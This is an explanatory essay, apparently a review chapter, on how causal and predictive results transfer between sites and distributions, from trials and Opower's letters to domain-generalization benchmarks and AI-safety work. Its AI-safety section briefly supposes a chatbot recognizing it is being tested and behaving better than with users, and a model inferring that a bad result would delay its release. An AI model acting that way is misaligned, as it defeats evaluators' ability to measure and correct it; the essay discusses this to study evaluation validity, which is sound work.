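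A trial and an emulation can disagree even when the emulation is correct. *Comparing randomized trials* (Chiu and Dahabreh, 2026) shows that even two perfectly run trials of the same treatment can disagree after adjustment for differences between their participants, because taking part in a trial can itself affect outcomes. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack from 10% to 6% in ordinary care. If a trial's extra check-ups lower the risk by 2 points in both groups, the effect is still 4 points. If the check-ups help only untreated patients, the trial finds risks of 8% and 6%, an effect of 2 points. An emulation that found an effect of 4 points would then be correct for ordinary care but disagree with the trial.

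### What would settle the question

Corrections work best when the comparison group comes from the same place and the same data source, and when there are several earlier measurements of the outcome. It also helps if researchers know how people came to be treated. Imbens and Xu give the example of a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which recorded six years of earnings before the win. Winners of large and small prizes differed beforehand, but the placebo tests showed no sign of remaining bias.

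In 2008, William Shadish, M. H. Clark and Peter Steiner directly tested whether statistical adjustment can replace random assignment. They assigned 445 students at random to one of two studies. In one, a lottery decided whether a student received mathematics or vocabulary training, and in the other, the students chose. Both studies used the same training, tests and timing, so only the method of assignment differed. Adjusting for many covariates removed most of the bias from self-selection. Demographic covariates alone removed little, and in a later analysis, earlier scores and students' liking for the subjects mattered most. The training was brief, though, and people probably have stronger and harder-to-observe reasons for entering a jobs programme than for choosing a vocabulary lesson.

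These examples suggest that statistical correction sometimes works, but that even a good estimator doesn't make trials unnecessary. Heckman's *Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation Revisited* (1991, updated 2020) compares economists' two waves of enthusiasm for randomized trials to religious awakenings, and expects the second to run into the same limits as the first. But his criticism is about which questions trials can answer, and it doesn't reduce the error in LaLonde's comparisons.

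More work on the National Supported Work data is unlikely to settle how often corrections succeed. The benchmark is public, so anyone who develops a method on these data already knows the answer it should give. It is also imprecise. With earnings as variable as those of LaLonde's men, a trial would need about 8,000 men in each group to reduce the standard error from $476 to $100. A more decisive test would use many large trials, chosen in advance. Analysts would commit to a comparison group, a method and a rule for rejecting their own estimate before seeing each trial's result. The rejection rule matters most in practice, because researchers who rely on a correction usually have no trial to check it against.

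## How much effects differ from place to place

How well a trial's result applies elsewhere depends on how much true effects vary between sites and whether recorded differences between the sites predict that variation. Campbell and Cronbach had little data on either question.

Measuring how much effects differ from place to place takes many trials of the same treatment, each large enough to separate real variation from chance. Evaluators of job training under the US Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 approached 200 training sites, and 16 agreed to take part. The sites averaged only 270 people each, and Heckman and Jeffrey Smith later showed that the results were consistent with the same effect at every site.

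### Opower's 111 trials

*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) uses data from 111 randomized trials of letters that the company Opower mails to households for electricity utilities. Each letter compares the household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size and gives tips on saving energy. Fifty-eight American utilities had run these trials by February 2013, covering 8.6 million households.

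The letters cut electricity use by 1.31% on average in the first year, but the effect ranged from 0.50% at one site to 2.63% at another. The standard deviation across sites was 0.45 percentage points and the average standard error was only 0.18, so sampling error explains little of the variation. Without sampling error, the standard deviation would be roughly 0.41 points, about a third of the average effect. This is a lot for a treatment that hardly changes from site to site.

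Allcott had detailed records on 508,000 households at the first ten sites, which were spread around the country. He used these records to predict the average effect at the next 101 sites, adjusting for household characteristics such as electric heating, floor area and whether the home had a pool.

| | Average saving |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, no adjustment | about 1.7% |
| Predicted for later sites, regression | 1.92% |
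| Predicted for later sites, reweighting | 1.67% |
| Measured at later sites | 1.26% |

Reweighting left the error almost unchanged, and the regression made it worse. At the first ten sites, homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others. These homes made up 12% of the sample there and 36% at the later sites, so the regression predicted a larger effect at the later sites, but the true effect was smaller. In a nationwide programme, errors like these would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. The predictions for individual sites had no correlation with the effects that Opower later measured.

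### Which utilities joined first

Even if effects vary, ten trials can predict the average of the next hundred if the reasons for joining early are unrelated to the size of the effect. Opower's early sites did not meet this condition. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more to the letters. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited for evidence from others, and the letters had smaller effects on their customers. Many utilities also started with their heaviest users, who have more electricity to save, and then extended the programme to other households. On average, each new site within a utility saved 0.09 points less than the one before.

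Sites that started a year later saved about 0.17 percentage points less. The utilities' recorded characteristics explained just under a third of this decline. Allcott therefore warns that even a forecast based on all 111 sites could be wrong for the rest of the country.

Meng's formula for the error of a sample mean applies to sites as well as to survey respondents. With ten sites out of 111, the factor √((1 − f)/f) is about 3.2. The spread of effects across sites is 0.45 points, so an overestimate of about 0.36 (1.67 instead of 1.31) implies a correlation of about 0.25 between starting early and having a large effect. If Opower had chosen the ten sites at random, the correlation would typically have been below 0.1 and the error about 0.14. Allcott also compared estimates from sites in the order they joined with estimates from random draws. Those based on the order of joining were clearly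 worse until all but the last 10 to 30 sites had joined. Adjusting for the characteristics of utilities was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. With more sites it helped, but it still did worse than random sampling.

Similar selection occurs in medicine. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation on hardened arteries in the neck and admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials found that the operation worked, its use nearly doubled. John Wennberg and colleagues reported in 1998 that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials and that some patients there might have done better with drugs.

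Even so, a trial elsewhere can be a better guide than a weak local study. Allcott tested this with Opower's data by estimating the savings without control groups, first by comparing households' use before and after the letters, and then by also adjusting for use at other utilities in the same state. These local estimates had larger errors than trial results from other sites. Cronbach's preference for local evidence depends on such comparisons being fairly accurate, which they were not in Opower's case.

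### Development and education programmes

The letters are unusually uniform, but development programmes also depend on staff, budgets and local institutions. Vivalt (2015) points out in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Impact Evaluation* that even similar programmes in similar settings have given different results. In Kenya, for example, Tessa Bold and colleagues found that hiring extra teachers on short contracts raised test scores when a charity ran the scheme, but not when the government did.

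*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt 2020) pooled many impact evaluations collected through AidGrade, a research non-profit Vivalt founded. An early version covered 600 papers on 20 types of programme (Vivalt, *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*). Effects varied a great deal, though accounting for the studies' characteristics appreciably reduced the unexplained variation. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after controlling for sample size. This matters because governments are usually the ones who expand a programme after a successful trial.

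One version of *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, as quoted in a forum post of the same title, reports that after one study finds a significant positive effect, the next has a 32% chance of doing the same, a 61% chance of finding nothing significant and a 7% chance of finding a significant negative effect. The 61% is weak evidence that effects differ, since small studies often miss real effects. The 7% is stronger evidence, because if the true effect were positive and the same everywhere, chance would produce a significant negative result less than 2.5% of the time.

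Evaluators of education programmes also tend to choose their sites, and Olsen, Orr and colleagues (2013), in *External Validity in Policy Evaluations that Choose Sites Purposively*, say that most evaluations with several sites select them non-randomly. To find out how much this matters, Bell, Orr and colleagues (2012), in *Estimates of External Bias in Impact Evaluations that Select Sites Purposively*, used data on Reading First, a federal programme that funded reading instruction for young children. The data covered every school district in 15 states, so the researchers could compare the effect in a chosen subset of districts with a benchmark effect for all of them.

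In *Estimates of External Validity Bias When Impact Evaluations Select Sites Nonrandomly*, Bell, Olsen and colleagues (2016) took the lists of districts that had joined 11 other education studies and estimated what an evaluation of Reading First would have found if it had included only those districts. On average, the estimate would have been about 0.1 standard deviations of pupils' scores lower than the effect in the wider population. Many school programmes have effects no larger than that. This error is in the opposite direction from Opower's, so a researcher can't assume that volunteers always make a programme look better than it is.

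### Replications in psychology

Psychologists have run the largest tests in which the treatment is nearly identical everywhere, often a short text or question on a screen. In Many Labs 2, published by Richard Klein and colleagues in 2018, teams repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the 28 replications found a significant effect in the original direction. Effects varied between samples by more than chance for 11 of the 28, mostly those with larger effects. The standard deviation of the true effect across samples was above 0.2 for only one finding, on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation of the outcome itself. Klein and colleagues concluded that differences between samples explained little of the failure to replicate.

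Variation of this size can still matter. A spread of 0.1, which the project counted as slight, would be two thirds of the median effect in the replications (0.15). The samples averaged about 120 people, which gives each estimate a standard error of about 0.18, so a test could easily miss a spread of 0.1.

Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, examined why the results of an original study and its replication differ. They reweighted the replication's participants to match the original's and measured how much of the gap disappeared. They then also matched the mediators, the intermediate variables through which the treatment is supposed to work. The remaining gap came from chance, publication bias or unrecorded differences. They found little evidence that recorded differences contributed appreciably. Some studies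 were too noisy to tell, but others provided strong evidence that an unrecorded factor mattered.

### Reweighting from one site to another

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, tested reweighting on a much larger scale. They used 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, drawn from two projects: Many Labs 1, which repeated 13 findings at 36 sites, and the Pipeline project, in which 25 laboratories repeated experiments on moral judgement. For every pair of sites, they used the full results from one and only the participants' characteristics from the other, such as age, gender, education, income and political views, to calculate a range that should contain the second site's estimate 95% of the time.

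Ranges that ignored the differences between sites contained the second site's estimate too rarely. Reweighting didn't solve the problem and sometimes made the ranges worse, because they left out the uncertainty that remained after the adjustment. Reweighted estimates were not reliably closer to the second site's result either. Jin and colleagues judged the method by how often its ranges were right, not by the percentage of the gap it removed. They do cite such a percentage from Benjamin Lu and colleagues, who found in 2023 that differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites in welfare-to-work experiments.

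The shift in an effect between two sites has two parts:

total shift = shift due to covariates + shift among people with the same covariates

When the training course moves from the 600 workers to the region with fixed pay scales, its effect falls by 1.75 an hour. Differences in schooling account for 0.5 of that and the pay scales for 1.25. Reweighting can correct only the first part. Researchers have usually assumed that the second part is zero or, like Manski, allowed for the worst case.

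As a middle course, Jin and colleagues propose using the visible shift to estimate how large the invisible one might be. They measure the visible shift as the root-mean-square difference between the sites' covariates, in standard deviations. To measure the invisible shift, they give each participant a score whose average equals the treatment effect. If half the participants receive the treatment, the score is 2y for a treated person with outcome y and −2y for an untreated one. The invisible shift is the change between sites in the average of the part of this score that covariates don't predict, divided by that part's standard deviation.

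On these scales, the invisible shift was smaller than the visible shift for most pairs of sites, and it tended to be larger where the visible shift was larger. A researcher can therefore build a range around the reweighted estimate by adding and subtracting the visible shift times the standard deviation of the unpredicted part of the score. For most hypotheses, these ranges contained the second site's estimate about 95% of the time, and they were much narrower than worst-case ranges.

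These ranges can still be wide. Suppose two sites differ by 0.2 standard deviations on every covariate, and the outcome has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The unpredicted part of the score then has a standard deviation of about 2, so the margin is about 0.4 either way. Most of the effects in Many Labs 2 were smaller than 0.4, so such a range would often leave the direction of the effect in doubt.

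Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small chance events change how common each kind of person is at a site. These events affect recorded and unrecorded traits about equally. But much of the variation in the score comes from who received the treatment, and the experimenters fix the share of people treated at every site. The standardized invisible shift should therefore usually be the smaller of the two.

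The model doesn't apply if someone chose the differences between sites. If every site recruits to the same quotas for age, gender and education, the visible shift is zero and no longer indicates how much unrecorded traits differ. Jin and colleagues also tested 13 groups of participants that other researchers had chosen to be unlike each other. The margins still worked but were wider than necessary, presumably because those researchers had varied the recorded traits more than the unrecorded ones. Opower would be a harder case, because the utilities that joined early did so partly for reasons that made the letters work better.

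### Why the studies disagree

How much effects vary depends partly on the treatment. A question on a screen depends little on its surroundings, whereas a nutrition programme like the one Cartwright discusses needs trained staff and mothers who control the family's food. But Opower's letters were also nearly the same everywhere, and their effects still varied fivefold, so standardizing a treatment doesn't guarantee similar effects. Variation also depends on the outcome. A home's heating and size affect how much electricity it can save, but they hardly affect how its occupants answer a questionnaire.

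The studies also differ in how sites joined. The Pipeline project's leader invited laboratories where the original finding was expected to replicate, which probably kept the variation in effects low, while any laboratory could volunteer for Many Labs 1. Opower's utilities joined when the programme suited them. When sites join for reasons unrelated to the effect, a forecast for any single site is less certain, but the errors tend to cancel over many sites. The errors in forecasts from Opower's early sites mostly went in the same direction, so adding more early sites did not remove them.

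Campbell's followers can fairly say that Opower's result generalizes by their standard, because its letters saved electricity at all 111 sites, and that trials elsewhere were a better guide than weak local studies. But they also recommended replication, and the forecast from ten replications was about a third too high. Cronbach and Cartwright can claim support from Vivalt's finding that it matters who runs a programme. There is less evidence that local knowledge helps, because none of these studies tested whether people who knew a site could predict its effect.

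The results are discouraging for researchers who reweight, at least on the usual demographic covariates, but they don't show that reweighting fails when the covariates include whatever changes the effect. Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formulas never justified these adjustments, since a correct diagram for Opower would have an S-node pointing to electricity use. With that diagram, however, their procedure might have returned no formula, and a utility would still have had to decide whether to send the letters. Manski's followers can argue that researchers should have reported a range in nearly all these cases. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that the range need not be as wide as the worst case if the differences between sites are accidental.

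## Whether causal predictors hold up better after a shift

Reweighting on the usual covariates did little to make treatment effects from one site hold at another. For predicting an outcome, researchers who look for invariant predictors suggest building models on the outcome's direct causes, which they expect to lose less accuracy in a new place. Since 2020, other researchers have tested this on many datasets, and ordinary models that use every available input have usually done as well or better.

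### The worst case and milder cases

The argument for causal predictors, which Nastl and Hardt (2024) recall in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, is that a model using all the direct causes is guaranteed the smallest worst-case error. This holds however extreme the interventions on the covariates, provided that the outcome comes about in the same way in the new population.

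Most shifts are milder than the worst case. In the earlier example of predicting pay from schooling and train travel, the strength of the link between pay and train travel, γ, was 1 in the training cities. The rule that uses both covariates has lower error than the rule that uses schooling alone as long as γ is between about 0.38 and 2.62, so train travel would still be worth including if the link lost 60% of its strength.

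A rule can also lose less accuracy than another after a shift and still be less accurate. If γ falls to 0.5, the schooling rule loses nothing but still predicts worse than the rule with both covariates. Researchers call the change in performance the shift gap, and even a model that doesn't use its inputs can have a very small shift gap.

### DomainBed and the choice of a model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared methods for generalizing to new domains under the same conditions. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons of the same kinds of object. They trained on all the domains but one and tested on the one left out. They tried 20 random settings for each of nine algorithms, including IRM and ordinary training on the pooled data. With three repeats of the whole study,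 they trained 45,900 networks.

Someone then has to choose among the 20 models without seeing labels from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried two ways of doing this, and a third that does use labelled images from the test domain. The table gives average percentage accuracy in the test domains.

| Images used to choose the model | Ordinary training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
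|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused images from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| One whole training domain at a time | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the researchers chose the model. IRM clearly beat it on Colored MNIST, by about 12 points, but only when the researchers used images from the test domain to choose the model. Colored MNIST is arguably the only one of the seven datasets that tests what IRM is for, though. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the others, the domain changes how the images look but probably not which label an image should have.

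They argue that choosing a model is at least as hard a learning problem as fitting one, because it needs its own assumption about the test domain. The first method assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains, but that is what is in doubt. The second assumes that all the domains are drawn from one wider collection. Nobody can test either assumption without data from the test domain, so they consider an algorithm incomplete unless its designers say how to choose its settings.

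Averages can also hide the failures that causal methods aim to prevent. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports Colored MNIST results for each domain. The baseline methods did well where colour had its usual relation to the label and badly where that relation was reversed. The gap between the worst domain and the typical one was much smaller once the data included another domain with reversed colours.

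### Accuracy on the line

WILDS, by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), is a collection of datasets with shifts that arose in practice rather than in simulation. It includes satellite images, photographs of wild animals and slides of human tissue. Models trained in the ordinary way were considerably less accurate under these shifts, and existing methods for handling shifts did not close the gap.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested models on some of these datasets and on variants of the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When they plotted each model's accuracy before the shift against its accuracy after it, the points lay close to a line on most of the datasets, whatever the model's architecture, settings or amount of training. The models all lost accuracy, but those that did better on familiar data also did better on new data. If that holds, improving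 ordinary accuracy is a reliable way to improve accuracy after a shift, and there is little need for special methods. The correlation was weaker on some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and on the tissue slides.

### Which shifts occur in tables

Most of these tests used images, and people usually label an image by looking at it, so a picture of a camel has the same label everywhere. But the columns in a table rarely contain everything that determines the outcome, so two people of the same age, schooling and occupation may earn different amounts in California and Puerto Rico.

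Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how often this matters. Their testbed, WhyShift, uses five datasets from US census and traffic records, with 22 methods and over 86,000 model configurations. They split each loss of accuracy into a part due to changes in the mix of covariates and a part due to changes in p(y|x). They did this by reweighting the source and the target to a common mix of the kinds of people or trips found in both. Any remaining loss between the two must come from changes in p(y|x).

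Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 source–target pairs. The paper attributes most of the loss to changes in p(y|x) in 80% of these pairs by one count and 87% by another. The table gives the paper's seven illustrations. R² measures how closely the relationship between accuracy before and after the shift fits a straight line, with 1 being a perfect fit.

| Prediction and shift | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to p(y\|x) | R² |
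|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly old (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

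Accuracy before and after the shift had a nearly linear relationship when the covariates shifted, but not when p(y|x) did. This pattern is loose, since the taxi data have the largest share due to p(y|x) but a middling R² rather than the lowest.

This limits the value of importance weighting, which corrects only the mix of covariates. Between California and Puerto Rico, about 9 of the 10.3 points lost came from p(y|x), so even perfect weights could address only about one point. The researchers found that the relation between covariates and outcome differed most for college-educated people in business and education jobs, and suggested collecting outcomes from that group in Puerto Rico.

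The 169 pairs are not a random sample of shifts, because the researchers counted only pairs with large losses. The result also doesn't settle whether causal predictors hold up better, because p(y|x) can change in two ways. If well-paid people stop taking the train, a model that drops train travel will do better. If employers adopt a fixed pay scale that ignores schooling, the causal model fails too. Liu and Wang's team suspected missing variables, which would make the second kind of change common.

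### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt used 16 tabular tasks to test whether causal predictors hold up better after a shift. Fourteen came from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which covers health, education, finance and public policy. They classified each task's features by consulting research and, for medical tasks, a practitioner. In the diabetes prediction task, they classified education and past smoking as causal. Obesity and exercise were "arguably causal", because people with diabetes may also change their habits. High blood pressure was anticausal, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

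They trained about 42,000 models on the different feature sets and chose each method's settings by its accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, up to sampling error, models with every feature had the highest accuracy both before and after the shift. The larger "arguably causal" set did better than the strictly causal one.

Models with all the features also had a significantly smaller shift gap in seven tasks. Models with only the causal features had a clearly smaller gap in just one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the model gave every patient the same prediction. The researchers could test anticausal features in five tasks, and adding them to the causal features improved accuracy after the shift in all five. IRM and four other causal methods never beat standard models that used the arguably causal features.

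They also tested whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain the result. Predictors that dropped any one feature from the causal set, or used one of 500 random subsets drawn for each task, almost never beat predictors that used every feature. The exception was a task predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, where removing the skill being tested helped. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception does not support the view that causal predictors hold up better.

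The causal sets were sometimes very small, however. In the two intensive-care tasks, the researchers counted only five of the 7,491 features as causal. The guarantee is for a model that has all the causes, and a model with five is far from that. The arguably causal set had 1,445 features in these tasks and still did no better than the full set. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these. One explanation they offer is that domains may differ only in how common each kind of person is. The best rule in one domain would then be the best in all of them, and a developer should use every feature to get close to it. WhyShift's results suggest that this is usually not the case when losses are large.

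### Replies from 2025

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three tasks where causal features had done worst. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, such as race and place of birth for income, had the least stable relation to the outcome. Many others were almost perfectly stable. They argue that either the causal labels were wrong or unrecorded factors were affecting both the features and the outcome.

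They also simulated a case in which the causal predictor wins. The outcome is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of other features, and s is 1 in training. When s stays at 1, the model with all the features is better. When s becomes −1, the causal one is better. If x and r are unrelated, the crossover is at s = 0.5, so the other features must lose half their strength before it pays to drop them. The simulation is weaker support for causal knowledge than it looks. Read as a causal equation, it makes r a cause of y whose effect has changed. It shows that dropping unstable features pays, but not that knowing the causes would identify them.

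Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that affect both covariates and outcome and differ between environments. Suppose a year of schooling raises hourly pay by $1 within every region, but because of unrecorded differences in local industry, the mean wage is $30 where people average 10 years of schooling and $20 where they average 14. If schooling varies little within regions, a model trained on the pooled data will predict lower pay for people with more schooling. In a simulation like this, IRM and two similar methods made the same mistake as ordinary regression.

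Adding each region's average schooling to the model corrects the slope, because the average stands in for the missing information about industry. Invariance methods do the opposite and avoid features that differ between environments. Non-causal covariates can help in the same way as average schooling, because they may carry information about the hidden factor. In a new region, the correction is right only if average schooling is related to industry in the same way as in the original regions.

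Wang and Liu's team expanded WhyShift into *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (last revised August 2025), which covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Shifts in p(y|x) were still the most common, and methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones. Details such as the type of model mattered more than the robust methods' own settings.

### Whether broad pretraining changes the picture

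A developer can also start from a model already trained on very broad data. The best-known exception to accuracy on the line is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web and released in 2021. It kept far more of its accuracy on altered versions of ImageNet than ordinary models that were equally accurate on the original. Alex Fang and colleagues traced this mainly to the diversity of its training images.

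This success is hard to interpret because the pretraining data may have included images like those in the test, so the shift may not have been new to the model. The same doubt applies to DomainBed, where ordinary training started from pretrained networks on most datasets. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of the task does not address pretrained weights, although the test domain is supposed to be unseen.

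The gains are less clear for tables. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) evaluates nine models pretrained to make predictions on new tables, including several versions of TabPFN. All nine did worse after a shift, by 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the type of shift, and the models that did better before the shift still tended to do better after it. Pretraining can't supply local facts missing from a table's columns. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) tries to add some of these facts by having a language model encode each row together with background information about the place.

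### A test that would be fair to both sides

The benchmarks so far can't settle whether causal predictors hold up better after a shift, because in most of them nobody knows the true causes. When a causal feature set loses, the researchers may have chosen the wrong features. Causal features do win on Colored MNIST, but critics can object that the dataset was built to produce that result.

Gene experiments avoid both complaints. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from that of others, using data in which experimenters had intervened on known genes. Pooling the data and using all the predictors worked well in the 39 problems where the intervention was on a cause of the target gene. In the other problems, the intervention was on a gene that was strongly correlated with the target but didn't cause it, and using an invariant subset of the predictors led to less severe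 errors than pooling. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) also reports that causal constraints helped when the correlations among the covariates changed.

A fair test could extend this design by changing one thing at a time, by known amounts. Experimenters would vary the mix of covariates, then the link between the outcome and one of its effects, then the mechanism that produces the outcome. The model with all the features should do better under the first change. The causal model should do better under the second once the change is large enough, which in the train example means γ below 0.38. Neither model has any guarantee under the third. Both would be the same type of model, with the same number of tuning attempts and the same pretraining or none. Experimenters would also decide beforehand how to choose a model without using outcomes from the target. They should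 report results for the worst domain as well as the average, and include a constant guess for comparison.

That would show when causal predictors predict better, but not how often such conditions occur. To find out, researchers would have to draw pairs of real places at random, without first looking for large losses. They would then measure how often a link between an outcome and its effects weakens past the crossover point, and how often an unrecorded variable causes the trouble.

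## What machine learning and AI safety took from this work

Machine-learning researchers work on many problems that econometricians and methodologists studied earlier, but they didn't necessarily learn from that work. Shimodaira's covariate shift is equivalent to Rubin's missingness at random, yet he seems to have reached it from the theory of misspecified models. An older description of a failure shows only that someone described it first. Establishing influence requires a citation or an acknowledged debt, but a missing citation doesn't rule influence out, since ideas also spread through textbooks and colleagues.

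### Which failures the older work had described

| What goes wrong between training and use | Example | Earlier description |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded causes affect which cases are in the data | An employer sees the job performance only of people it hired | Gronau and Heckman on wages, 1974 |
| The mix of inputs changes | A model trained on young patients is used on old ones | Survey weights, 1952; Rubin, 1976 |
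| The model meets a kind of input it never saw | A cleaning robot encounters its first pet | Manski on extrapolation |
| Several rules fit the training data and disagree elsewhere | A game-playing agent runs to where the coin used to be | Manski on identification |
| The relation of outcome to inputs changes | Equally schooled people earn less in a new region | Cronbach on settings, 1982 |
| The test score doesn't measure the intended ability | An agent finds the answers online | Cook and Campbell on construct validity, 1979 |
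| The model recognizes that it is being tested | A chatbot behaves better in tests than with users | In part: Campbell and Stanley, 1963 |
| The model changes its own inputs | A chatbot's answers affect what users ask next | Hardly at all |

A 2022 paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Their agents learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end. Nothing in training distinguished "get the coin" from "reach the end". This is an identification problem in Manski's sense, because training on more levels of the same kind would not have distinguished the two goals either.

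Campbell and Stanley warned that people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently. In a randomized trial this often does little harm, because if both groups react in the same way, subtracting one average from the other cancels out the reaction. A safety test usually has no control group and measures how often the model misbehaves, so any change in behaviour during the test directly affects the result. A model might also infer that a bad result would delay its release, and the older literature does not address treatments that react to their own evaluation.

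The older methods also assume that the target population does not change while the researcher studies it. Deaton and Cartwright's example of cocoa farmers, whose extra output lowers the price, is an exception. In a conversation, a user's messages depend on the model's earlier answers, so replacing the model changes the population of conversations, and there is no fixed target population to weight towards.

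### The citation trail to "Concrete Problems"

Machine learning researchers drew on the econometric work. Both Zadrozny and Huang's team cited Heckman in the 2000s, and others later explicitly adapted his method to build selection models for search rankings and domain generalization.

The influence of this work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, is much harder to trace. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an influential research agenda, described five problems, the last of which was robustness to distributional change (section 7). Its example is a robot that learns to use harsh chemicals on factory floors and then uses them to clean an office. The goal was a model that would usually perform well on a new distribution and detect when it was performing badly.

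Amodei and colleagues begin with covariate shift and importance weighting, citing Shimodaira and a 2009 book on dataset shift. They warn that the weights can have a very large or even infinite variance. They also call the covariate shift assumption "untestable", which they consider especially worrying because a model could fail silently. Manski had also concluded that assumptions about missing wages couldn't be tested. He responded by reporting a range, whereas Amodei and colleagues mostly look for ways to detect the failure and then act cautiously or ask a human.

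The strongest borrowing from econometrics is in their discussion of partially specified models, which make assumptions about some aspects of a distribution and none about the rest. They give the example

y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + v, with E[v | x] = 0

Here ⟨w*, x⟩ is a weighted sum of the inputs and v is noise of any shape. The condition on v is enough to identify the weights w*, which remain best if the mix of inputs changes. The work cited for this approach is Lars Peter Hansen's on the generalized method of moments, Denis Sargan's on instrumental variables, and Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin's (a different Rubin) on limited-information maximum likelihood.

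The example assumes away the problem Heckman studied, in which E[v | x] can be zero among all women but nonzero among those who work. Training data often have the same problem, so someone who knew Heckman's paper might have pointed this out.

Amodei and colleagues also discuss ways to estimate a model's error in a new place without any labels there. Suppose three classifiers answer yes-or-no questions, are equally accurate, and make their errors independently. If each pair agrees 68% of the time, each must be right 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This method assumes independent errors instead of covariate shift. If all three learned from the same selected data, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement will make them look more accurate than they are. Imbens and Xu similarly found that estimators of the job programme's effect agreed on wrong answers.

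The paper describes counterfactual reasoning as helpful because a distribution shift is a kind of counterfactual, and cites Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work, Donald Rubin's 1974 paper on causal effects and Pearl's 2009 overview of causal inference. Its 170 references don't include Rubin's 1976 paper on missing data, any of the transportability papers, or anything by Heckman, Manski or Campbell. The paper also suggests training on many distributions, based partly on one author's experience with speech recognition, but doesn't mention invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues had published the year before.

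Reference lists are imperfect evidence of influence. One of the three works that Amodei and colleagues cite for the generalized method of moments is "Networks and economic life", a chapter by the sociologists Walter Powell and Laurel Smith-Doerr. Amodei and colleagues may have meant to cite James Powell, the econometrician who dropped the normality assumption from Heckman's model, but this is a guess.

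Later safety work has not always searched more widely. Liu and colleagues' 2025 survey takes its formal definition of selection bias from Shimodaira and connects it to data pruning, in which a developer trains on a small, well-chosen part of a dataset to save computing power. This case is unusually easy because the developer chose the selection rule and has all the discarded examples, advantages that econometricians usually lack.

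### What robust agents must have learned

Some later researchers use the older work explicitly. In their 2024 paper *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt use Pearl's causal models to prove that any agent making good decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. This reverses the usual question, which is whether a causal model makes an agent robust.

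The proof works by recovering the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent earns a point for predicting correctly whether it will rain, and it rains naturally 30% of the time. A researcher tells the agent that a machine will produce rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is then

q + (1 − q) × 0.3

Suppose it naturally rains on 30% of days, and a researcher forces rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The probability of rain is then q + 0.3(1 − q). An optimal agent switches from predicting "dry" to predicting "rain" when this probability passes one half, at a q of about 0.29. A researcher who didn't know the natural rate could find the switching point and calculate the 30% from it. By intervening on other variables, such as cloud cover, the researcher can work out how each variable depends on the others. If the agent's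 choices are slightly worse than optimal, the resulting model of these dependencies is slightly wrong.

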